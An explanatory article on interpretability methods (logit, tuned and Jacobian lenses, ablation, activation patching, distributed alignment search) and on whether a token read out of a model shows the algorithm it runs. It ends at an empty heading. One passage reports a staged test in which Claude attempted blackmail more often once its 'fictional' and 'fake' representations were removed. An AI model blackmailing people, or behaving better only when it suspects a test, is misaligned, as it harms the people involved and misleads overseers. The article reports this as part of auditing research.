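# Does a Token Read from a Model's Activations Show Which Algorithm It Runs? Evidence from Arithmetic and Algorithmic Tasks

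## What a token in the middle of a calculation could mean

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. One of their tools, a lens, converts a language model's internal state into a ranked list of words. When researchers ask a model for the least common multiple of two numbers and apply a lens partway through the calculation, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appears near the top of the list, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. The model may be using a well-known method: multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. But textbooks often mention least common multiples and greatest common divisors together, and a model trained on such text could have learned to associate the two terms without ever using the method.

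### The parts of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or produce. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. Some ideas have no token of their own. For example, many models split numbers into digits, so 22 has no entry in the vocabulary, even though the model probably has a single internal representation of twenty-two, according to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which the AI company Anthropic requested as an assessment of its own research.

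Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token position it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is:

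residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. At the bottom of the stack, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token. "gcd" appears in the layers between, where the computation happens.

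Attention moves information between positions. In "the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is", attention brings information about the 4 and the 6 to the final position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, usually thousands per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

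A neuron often doesn't stand for a single concept. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no connection a person would recognise. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the activation space, and a direction in that space is a particular mix of the entries. The claim that a direction stands for "basketball" means that the residual stream lies further along it when basketball is relevant, and that pushing the stream along it makes the model's output more about basketball. Finding one such direction does not rule out others, because the model may spread the same concept over several layers and components. A direction that works well in experiments may therefore capture only part of the concept.

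A concept can also be present before the model uses it, or without the model using it at all. The *Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves its stored facts about Jordan at his surname, before the prompt mentions sport. This adds both "basketball" and "Chicago" to the residual stream. Later steps select "basketball" because it fits the prompt, while "Chicago" has no evident part in the answer.

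### Association or algorithm

When "gcd" appears in a model's activations on a least-common-multiple problem, the model may be computing the greatest common divisor as a step in its algorithm. It may instead have learned from text to associate "gcd" with such problems, in which case the token can appear whether or not the model computes the divisor.

An algorithm, for this purpose, is a set of intermediate values together with the rules that connect them to the inputs and the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise by treating an algorithm as a causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. Their example is a puzzle from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are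 alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain differing ones. A three-step algorithm for this checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, then whether those two results agree. The first two results are the intermediate values, and overwriting just one of them with the wrong value flips the final answer.

The answers alone may not show which algorithm produced them, or whether there was one in any interesting sense. To add 38 and 45, one program looks up the answer, 83, in a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. Another adds 8 and 5 to get 13, writes down the 3, carries the 1, and adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, which also gives 83. The two programs agree on every two-digit sum, but they work differently inside. Setting the carry to 0 in the second program would change its answer to 73, while the first has no carry to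 change. Even if someone wrote the word "carry" beside every table entry that would require a carry when worked by hand, the first program would display the word at the right moments without computing a carry. A learned association in a language model would look roughly like this.

Larger numbers would reveal the use of the table, which has no entry for 138 + 45. Geiger and colleagues tie good explanation to prediction partly for this reason, since knowing the algorithm should help predict what a system does with new inputs. New inputs help less when the candidate algorithms are all general procedures. To find the least common multiple of 4 and 6, one can list the multiples of each number until a common one appears (4, 8, 12; 6, 12). One can also split both into primes, 2 × 2 and 2 × 3, and multiply the highest power of each prime, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. Or one can divide the product, 24,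 by the greatest common divisor, 2. If carried out correctly, all three procedures give the same answer for every pair of positive whole numbers, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart. Only the last procedure has to compute the greatest common divisor as a step.

### Five claims about one word

What a person concludes from seeing "gcd" can be modest or ambitious. In order of increasing strength, the possible claims are:

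1. The token can be read out of the model's internal state.
2. The quantity that the token names is represented there.
3. The model's answer depends on that quantity.
4. The answer depends on it in the way a given algorithm requires.
5. No other route contributes to the answer.

A lens readout alone establishes only claim 1. The same word appears on every problem, even though the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2 and that of 10 and 15 is 5. Claim 2 requires something in the residual stream to vary with the value, so that a researcher could tell from the state whether the divisor is 2 or 5. A model with only a learned association could produce "gcd" both times without representing either number.

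Philosophers often use "represent" in a stricter sense. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions: a state must carry information about some property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Claim 2 requires only the first condition. The pairs puzzle shows that a state can carry information the system doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the puzzle, in which one variable still correctly records whether the first pair matches. But the answer comes from another variable that works directly from all four objects, and nothing downstream uses the first one. An observer who found only that first variable would have accurate information about a step that the circuit does not use to produce its answer.

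Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why more observation does not close this gap. They sort evidence on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, where two things occur together. The next is intervention, where someone changes one thing and watches the other. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. For example, a model's internal state might predict whether it will refuse a request only because an earlier layer holds some other concept that drives both the state and the refusal. Similarly, the words "least common multiple" and the two numbers in a question might produce a representation of the greatest common divisor by one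 path and the correct answer by another.

Testing Claim 3 therefore requires researchers to alter the quantity inside a running model and see whether the answer changes. Even a clear effect does not show which algorithm the model runs, because clumsy interference with a model's internals can produce wrong answers for many reasons. Claim 4 is harder to satisfy by accident, because the algorithm determines in advance which wrong answer should appear. If the model divides the product of 4 and 6 by their greatest common divisor, and researchers make it treat that divisor as 1, it should answer 24. But a model that divides 4 by the divisor first and then multiplies by 6 would also answer 24, so distinguishing the two methods would take a further test on the intermediate value.

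A deeper difficulty with claim 4 is that researchers have to choose which parts of the network correspond to which variables in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which shows that if correspondences can be of any complexity, every large enough network that solves a task and meets some mild technical conditions implements every algorithm for that task. In practice, most work on language models assumes simple, linear correspondences. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the permissive sense of "implements" because it gives a kind of control over the system, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. An explanation that helps to predict new cases needs variables that are native to the way the system works, and a tailor-made correspondence is unlikely to provide them.

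Claim 5 is the hardest to support because it concerns the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can correctly identify one computation that influences the output and still miss others that also do. For example, some neurons might compute a carry while others supply memorised sums, and both could add to the score of the same answer. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a successful intervention shows that changing one part of the model changes its behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that this part is *the* mechanism.

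### Finding variables and finding algorithms

The *Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* divides interpretability methods into two types. Variable interpretability finds the quantities and concepts that a model stores, and algorithm interpretability finds how the model computes them from one another. Knowing the variables can give clues about the algorithm. For (3 + 4) × 2, a 7 in the middle layers suggests that the model adds before it multiplies, while a 6 and an 8 would suggest that it multiplies out the bracket, since 6 + 8 is also 14. But the steps between these values are still inferred. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a similar point about its own lens. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present, but not how the model connects them.

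The token "gcd" is unusual because it seems to name the kind of processing under way and is not an input, an output or an intermediate value such as 2 or 5. Some researchers call such words meta-tokens. They are attractive because they might let researchers identify an algorithm from a readout without reconstructing its steps.

The difference matters to people who audit models, because they use readouts to form hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, and a word that is only an association would mislead them about the cause. In one staged test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. Removing the directions for these and related words raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so in this case the words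 did point to something that affected behaviour. According to the *Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, lenses are likely to be useful for generating such hypotheses, but many of the leads are likely to be false.

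## How tokens are read out of a model's internal state

The residual stream at one layer and one token position is a vector, written here as h. A lens uses h to produce a ranked list of tokens, and a token fires when it ranks near the top of that list. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they do to h before putting the result through the model's own output step.

### The logit lens

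After a transformer's last layer, a normalisation step (norm) rescales the residual stream to a standard size, and the fixed matrix W_U turns the result into scores. W_U has one row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector, so the score is high when the row and the vector point in similar directions. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

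The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these steps to a vector from the middle of the model:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in the last layers, where little remains to be added. It often fails in earlier layers, because layers also change how the model encodes information, and the unembedding matrix W_U fits only the final encoding.

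*J-Space* (2026), an explainer, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lower layers shown gave tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for the change of encoding with a learned map. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and a vector b and apply them before the output step:

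tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training sets A and b so that the tuned lens's readout matches the model's actual next-token prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well but is poor at showing the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", using "Mars" as an unstated intermediate step. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model's layers, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

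In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its bias term b, which is the same for every input and so does not depend on the activation being read. With b removed, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also inserts a matrix before the output step, but they compute that matrix from cause and effect inside the model, without training it to predict anything. The procedure for one layer is:

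1. Run the model on a text and take the residual stream at some position t.
2. Work out how a tiny change in each entry of that vector would change each entry of the residual stream at the top of the model, at position t and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix. If the entry in row 3, column 7 is 0.5, then raising the seventh number in h by 0.01 raises the third number at the top by about 0.005.
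3. Average the tables over all the positions and over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

In symbols, with h_t for the vector at the chosen layer:

J = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

If J were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Multiplying W_U by J gives one direction in activation space for each token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of h with that token's direction.

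The Jacobian for a single text reflects both a general tendency to make the model say a word and the particular use of a concept in that text. In a question about legs, for instance, "spider" pushes the model towards "eight", but in most other texts about spiders it does not. Averaging over unrelated texts largely removes that effect and keeps the tendency to say "spider". A top-ranked token is therefore one that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant.

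### How a word can fire by association

Suppose that a model is working on the least common multiple of 4 and 6. Its residual stream contains some amount, a, of the topic "least common multiple", and perhaps some amount, b, of the concept "greatest common divisor". The score of "gcd" is then roughly:

score ≈ a × (effect of the topic on saying "gcd") + b × (effect of the concept on saying "gcd") + everything else

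Both effects are averages over many texts. The first is probably positive because the two terms often occur together. If it is large enough, "gcd" can fire even when b is zero.

The second term can also be positive without any calculation. An earlier layer may have retrieved "greatest common divisor" along with other related concepts, much as a model retrieves "Chicago" when given "Michael Jordan". The lens would then correctly show that the concept is present, though the model might never use it.

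Readouts do contain such associations. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after Claude had read only the first few.

An instruction can have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with three other properties, such as verb tense, using 24 examples of each. The name of the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens. They also measured the real property separately, using activations with the J-lens directions removed. The instruction barely changed this measure, while real examples, such as Python code, changed it by three to six standard deviations. So "python" can appear strongly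 in the J-lens for code that the model still represents as JavaScript.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports an association competing with a correct step in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. One of these models, Ouro-2.6B, correctly answered "lira" when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. "Euro" still appeared in its readouts, at 259 combinations of layer and position in the second loop, and then fell to 188. "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. A second model, Huginn-0125, answered "Euro", and words connected with Italy appeared at only 5 combinations in the whole model. Wang and Reid attribute this error to the association between 2002 and currency. If they are right, an association can decide the answer, so showing that a word came from an association would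 not show that it had no effect.

### The readout as a forecast

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) gives another, mathematical way to see why related words appear. It treats the J-lens as an estimate of what the model will be ready to say from this point on. The paper defines f(h) as the average of the top-layer residual stream over the present and later positions, given h. The Jacobian at a particular h is the best linear approximation to f near that h, and the J-lens replaces these local approximations with their average.

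They then use a known result in statistics, Stein's lemma. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear regression of f(h) on h:

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov is the covariance, which measures how quantities vary together. In this case, Jh would be the best linear forecast of the model's average future state, apart from a constant, and the J-lens would list the words that fit the forecast. Real activations are not Gaussian and the layers are not linear, and both facts introduce errors. Yan and colleagues found that these errors were largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which would help explain why early readouts make little sense.

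Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs contributed most of the average. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one close by, so they mostly concerned the next token or two. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. When they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, known intermediate concepts reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. Leaving out the pairs that linked a position to itself reduced this number to 15.0 and made the lens worse at predicting the next token. They had hoped to separate upcoming words from concepts in use, but found the two closely tied. So if "gcd" is read from a model that is about to explain its working, the model may simply be getting ready to write the word.

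### Why a Jacobian and not a regression

Both the tuned lens and the J-lens put a matrix between h and the output step. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains why the method used to obtain this matrix should matter. A regression in effect shows what is usually present at the top of the model when "basketball" is present in the middle, including whatever the later layers tend to work out from basketball. A Jacobian measures what would change if there were very slightly more "basketball" in the middle. Such a small change does not set off new processing in the later layers, so the result should stay closer to what h already contains.

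The analysis by Yan and colleagues complicates this argument, since under their assumptions the average Jacobian is a regression slope. But they treat the top-layer states as depending on h alone, and in a transformer these states also depend on the residual stream at other positions. In "the least common multiple of 4 and 6", the state at "6" varies with the state at "multiple", and attention can carry information from both to later positions. A regression on the state at "6" would therefore attribute to it some of the influence of "multiple". A Jacobian avoids this mistake because it holds the other positions fixed. The argument for the Jacobian still holds, but only for some associations. The Jacobian does not remove associations already present in h, or those where a topic directly makes a word more likely.

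Experiments also favour the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model had to compute a known concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. On all six sets, the J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and associations, and larger for the other four sets, which included order of operations and planning a rhyme. The tuned lens came last, and on two sets it found almost none of the concepts. On the multi-step questions, removing a concept's J-lens direction disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

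Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from including later positions. The *Review* points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

### Readable but not used, and used but not readable

Two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether the model depends on what the J-lens shows. The first used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model's four tasks were to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched language partway through.

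They then swapped the passage's language for another one. For a Spanish passage, they measured how far the residual stream lay along the "Spanish" and "French" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. They did this at the tokens of the question. The results for the Spanish passage were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
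| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across all eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect in the other two kinds of task. A person looking only at the readouts could not have told which kinds of task the swap would affect.

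The model still needs some information about the language to write fluent Spanish. It could get this from the passage itself and from other encodings of the passage's language, because the swap altered only two directions, and only at the question. The experiment shows that continuing the text did not depend on the part of the state that produced the word "Spanish".

The second experiment shows the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages broken into lines of similar width. The model was good at continuing them with line breaks in the right place, which requires tracking roughly how many characters the line contains, yet number tokens were almost entirely absent from the readouts. In one passage, swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties did not move the line break.

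When the researchers instead asked for the character count of the same passage, number tokens appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The swap changed the answer to 65, close to the 66 that an exact exchange would give. When they asked for the first letter of the count, number tokens appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties.

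If "gcd" is absent from a readout, the model may still have computed a greatest common divisor. The prompt also affects which tokens appear. Asking a model to describe its method could bring up words that would not appear if it were asked only for the answer.

### Limits of the J-lens

Each J-lens direction belongs to one vocabulary item, so concepts without a token of their own appear in pieces or not at all. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for about 12,700 common words, using the average activation just before the model would say each one. It handled long words much better than the J-lens, but sometimes produced the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

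The J-lens may work less well for numbers. When the model had to give a simple fact about a country, such as its capital, swapping one country for another produced the expected new answer in 42 of 48 cases. Swapping one number word for another worked in none of 48 cases. Either the model handles small numbers somewhere else, or its representations of them do not match the number tokens. The failure does not extend to all arithmetic, because the J-lens did show intermediate results on some longer sums.

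In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. These layers may represent nothing that can be expressed in words, or the lens may fail to decode what they represent. The errors that Yan and colleagues measured make lens failure a plausible explanation for at least some of the noise. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top tokens they couldn't interpret.

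The *Review* expects both errors in the method and misreadings of the results to produce false leads, and it asks for data on how common these leads are. The way people use lenses adds to the risk. The top ten tokens at 25 layers and 20 positions make a list of 5,000 entries, which may well include a word that fits whatever the reader suspects.

### Results on other models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how its author and two colleagues rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B, another open Alibaba model, using only 25 texts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not on poetry or arithmetic. They thought they might have made mistakes or that the model might be weaker. Results on multi-step factual questions were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer, such as Paris, always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, such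 as France. The two may have been so closely related inside the model that changing one partly changed the other.

Wang and Reid found readable concepts in the same Qwen model and in both of their looped models, but the looped models needed several lenses. A single lens for Ouro, built in the usual way by measuring effects on the final state, showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. Separate lenses for the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. On Huginn, each lens worked only for the last one or two repetitions before the point it was built to predict. An empty readout can therefore mean that the lens was built to predict a point too far ahead.

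The J-lens failed most clearly in an independent test on GPT-2, an older family of small models. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 layers in the 355-million-parameter version. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead.

The choice of test accounts for part of this. In Claude too, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding unspoken intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not look for. Its poor results on tokens further ahead are harder to explain this way, because the J-lens takes later positions into account. Too little text is probably not the cause, since ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Claude, and going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference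 on GPT-2.

The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a J-lens to correct. Extreme activations at the start of each text may also have distorted the averages. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better. The models may also be too small to do much multi-step reasoning before producing a token, in which case any lens would find few intermediate concepts.

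## How interventions test whether a quantity is used

Besides lenses, researchers use probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity, such as a carry, from a model's activations. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for analysing and modifying language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate probe does not mean that the model uses the information. A lens readout does not show this either.

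Testing for use takes a causal intervention. Researchers run the model on an input, replace one part of its activations, o, with another value, õ, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare some output F, such as the score of the correct token, with its value in the normal run:

effect = F(run with o replaced by õ) − F(normal run)

The main methods differ in where õ comes from, and this limits what each of them can show.

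### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Researchers then usually measure how much worse the model does at the task. If ablating one attention head cuts a model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 40%, later layers evidently used something from that head. It could have been a partial sum, the position of the plus sign, or just the information that the task was addition, since losing any of these would produce wrong answers.

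Steering adds something to the activations. Researchers pick a direction v and add some multiple of it to the residual stream:

h_new = h + αv

Researchers can get v by averaging the activations over two groups of inputs, such as sums with and without a carry, and subtracting one average from the other. They then check whether the output changes as expected. They also choose α, and a large value can push the model far outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Steering can show that a direction is able to affect the answer, but the model may never use that direction in a normal run.

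### Activation patching

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run of the same model. Researchers run the model on a source input and record the activations at one site, such as the residual stream at layer 12 for the last token. They then run the model on a base input, overwrite the activations at that site with the recorded ones, and record its answer.

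*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers copy an activation from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site of the copied activation probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Researchers can map where a piece of information is at each stage by patching one site after another. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known version of this from 2022, causal tracing, which used facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The experimenters added random noise to the tokens "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored single activations from a clean run and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered. The results suggested that early MLP layers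 at the landmark's name retrieve the fact, and that later attention layers at the final token bring it there for the model to use.

### Adding three numbers

Patching gives more detailed evidence when a hypothesis predicts a particular new answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, possibly by adding a and b first.

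Let the base sum be 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the source sum be 5 + 1 + 8 = 14. Researchers copy one site from the source run into the base run. The answer should depend on what that site holds:

| What the site holds | What the model then adds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |
| a | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 8 | 13 |
| a + b | 6 + 4 | 10 |
| b + c | 2 + 9 | 11 |
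| a + c | 13 + 3 | 16 |
| The finished answer | (nothing left to add) | 14 |

Suppose the researchers had ablated the site and the model had answered 8. This error would show that the site matters, but it would fit every row except the first. An answer of 10 after patching is much more informative because only one row predicts it. It is wrong for both sums, so the model cannot have reached it by solving either of them correctly.

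A single answer of 10 could still be luck, since a damaged calculation might easily miss 9 by one. Researchers therefore test many pairs of sums, with predictions that differ from the correct answer by varying amounts. Three numbers from 1 to 10 have 28 possible totals, so general damage would rarely keep producing the predicted total.

Researchers also have to choose the pairs carefully. If the source were 5 + 1 + 7, patching a + b would give 6 + 4 = 10 and patching b + c would give 2 + 8 = 10, so the result could not distinguish the two hypotheses. If the first two source numbers added up to 5, patching a + b would leave the answer at 9 even if the model used that sum.

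Even with good pairs, an output of 10 has a second explanation. The site may hold a and b separately, before the model has added them, because copying both 5 and 1 also gives 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. One check is to look for a smaller part of the site that holds only a. Patching only that part should give 12.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this task to study GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. At each layer, the paper compares five hypotheses: the model has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three numbers.

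### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. It starts with an alignment, which matches each variable in an algorithm to some part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matched changes always have matching results. Changing the network's activations and translating what follows must give the same result as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. If τ stands for the translation:

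τ(network after a change) = algorithm after τ(the change)

Trained networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patched runs that give the algorithm's counterfactual answer ÷ all patched runs

For the hypothesis that a site holds a + b, the example above counts as a success only if the model answers 10.

A network can get every answer right and still have an imperfect IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes whether two true-or-false values are both true, and it is correct on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be patched between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 tests. The network's output differed from the algorithm's in six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%.

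What counts as a high score depends on the task. Guessing is right about 50% of the time when there are only two possible answers, but far less often on sums. Even a score of 100% covers only the changes the researchers tried. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also shows that more than one algorithm can fit the same network.

### Patching part of an activation

A low IIA can also mean that the researchers looked for the variable in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with another network, which checks whether two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, are both true. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both. The network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

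On the input (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to "true". But the neurons then sum to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researchers rotate the pair back by 20 degrees before swapping, each coordinate holds exactly one input and every swap works as predicted.

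A subspace patch applies the same idea to activations with thousands of dimensions. In the notation of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama calculates with cyclic concepts such as months, o is the original (base) input and c is the counterfactual (source) input. The patched activation is:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The k columns of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Rᵀh_o measures how far the base activation lies along each of these directions, and Rᵀh_c does the same for the source activation. The difference between them is how far to move along each direction, and multiplying it by R gives the change to the full activation.

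In a two-dimensional example, the patch acts along the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base activation h_o is (3, 1), and the source activation h_c is (5, 7). Their components along this direction are 2.6 and 8.6, so the patch moves the base activation by 6 and gives (3, 1) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 5.8). The result has the source's component along the chosen direction and keeps the base's component perpendicular to it.

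Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds R by training:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables. For many pairs of inputs, calculate the answer the algorithm would give if that variable took its value from the source.
2. Patch the network using a random R and compare its output with those answers.
3. Adjust R to make the counterfactual answers more likely, leaving the network itself unchanged.
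4. Measure IIA on new pairs.

The researchers still choose the layer, the position and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of directions.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects are alike. For an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the two results, IIA reached 100%, while alignments restricted to whole neurons reached at most 73%. For another algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in the last step, IIA was close to 50%, or chance, although in theory that algorithm solves the task equally well.

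The researchers could not find the first object's identity in the part of the activations that recorded whether the first pair matched, so the network seemed to have stored the comparison itself.

A second experiment had a different result. The language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implied the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a smaller part of that subspace behaved like a variable for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of about 97%. The subspace held the two words, and BERT had not yet computed the relation between them. The same ambiguity arises with the sum, where a site that holds a and b separately can be mistaken for one that holds a + b.

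### States that no input produces

Patching can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. In the sum example, the patched site holds 6 for a + b, while other parts of the model may still hold 2 and 3 for a and b. The model's behavior in this contradictory state may reveal little about how it normally adds.

Grant and colleagues show that patching commonly produces activations that differ from the model's natural ones. In their simplest example, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Patching takes the first coordinate from a point at the right-hand edge and the second from a point at the top edge, which gives a point outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. They also measured three kinds of real intervention, including DAS, and the patched activations differed from the natural ones in all three.

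The difference between altered and normal activations is often harmless, because later layers may ignore it. It is harmful when it activates neurons that are silent in normal use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with one neuron that never fires on normal inputs. When they added the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, the network switched to A, but in one of the two cases only because the silent neuron had fired. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network normally reaches A this way.

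They recommend testing interventions in many contexts and reporting how far each one moves the network from its normal states. They also add a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the difference between patched and natural activations without lowering IIA. The penalty makes hidden effects less likely but does not rule them out.

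Damage from an unnatural state would not usually produce the exact answer that an algorithm predicts. This argument is weaker for DAS, which searches for directions that produce that answer and may find an unnatural state that does so.

### Dormant pathways

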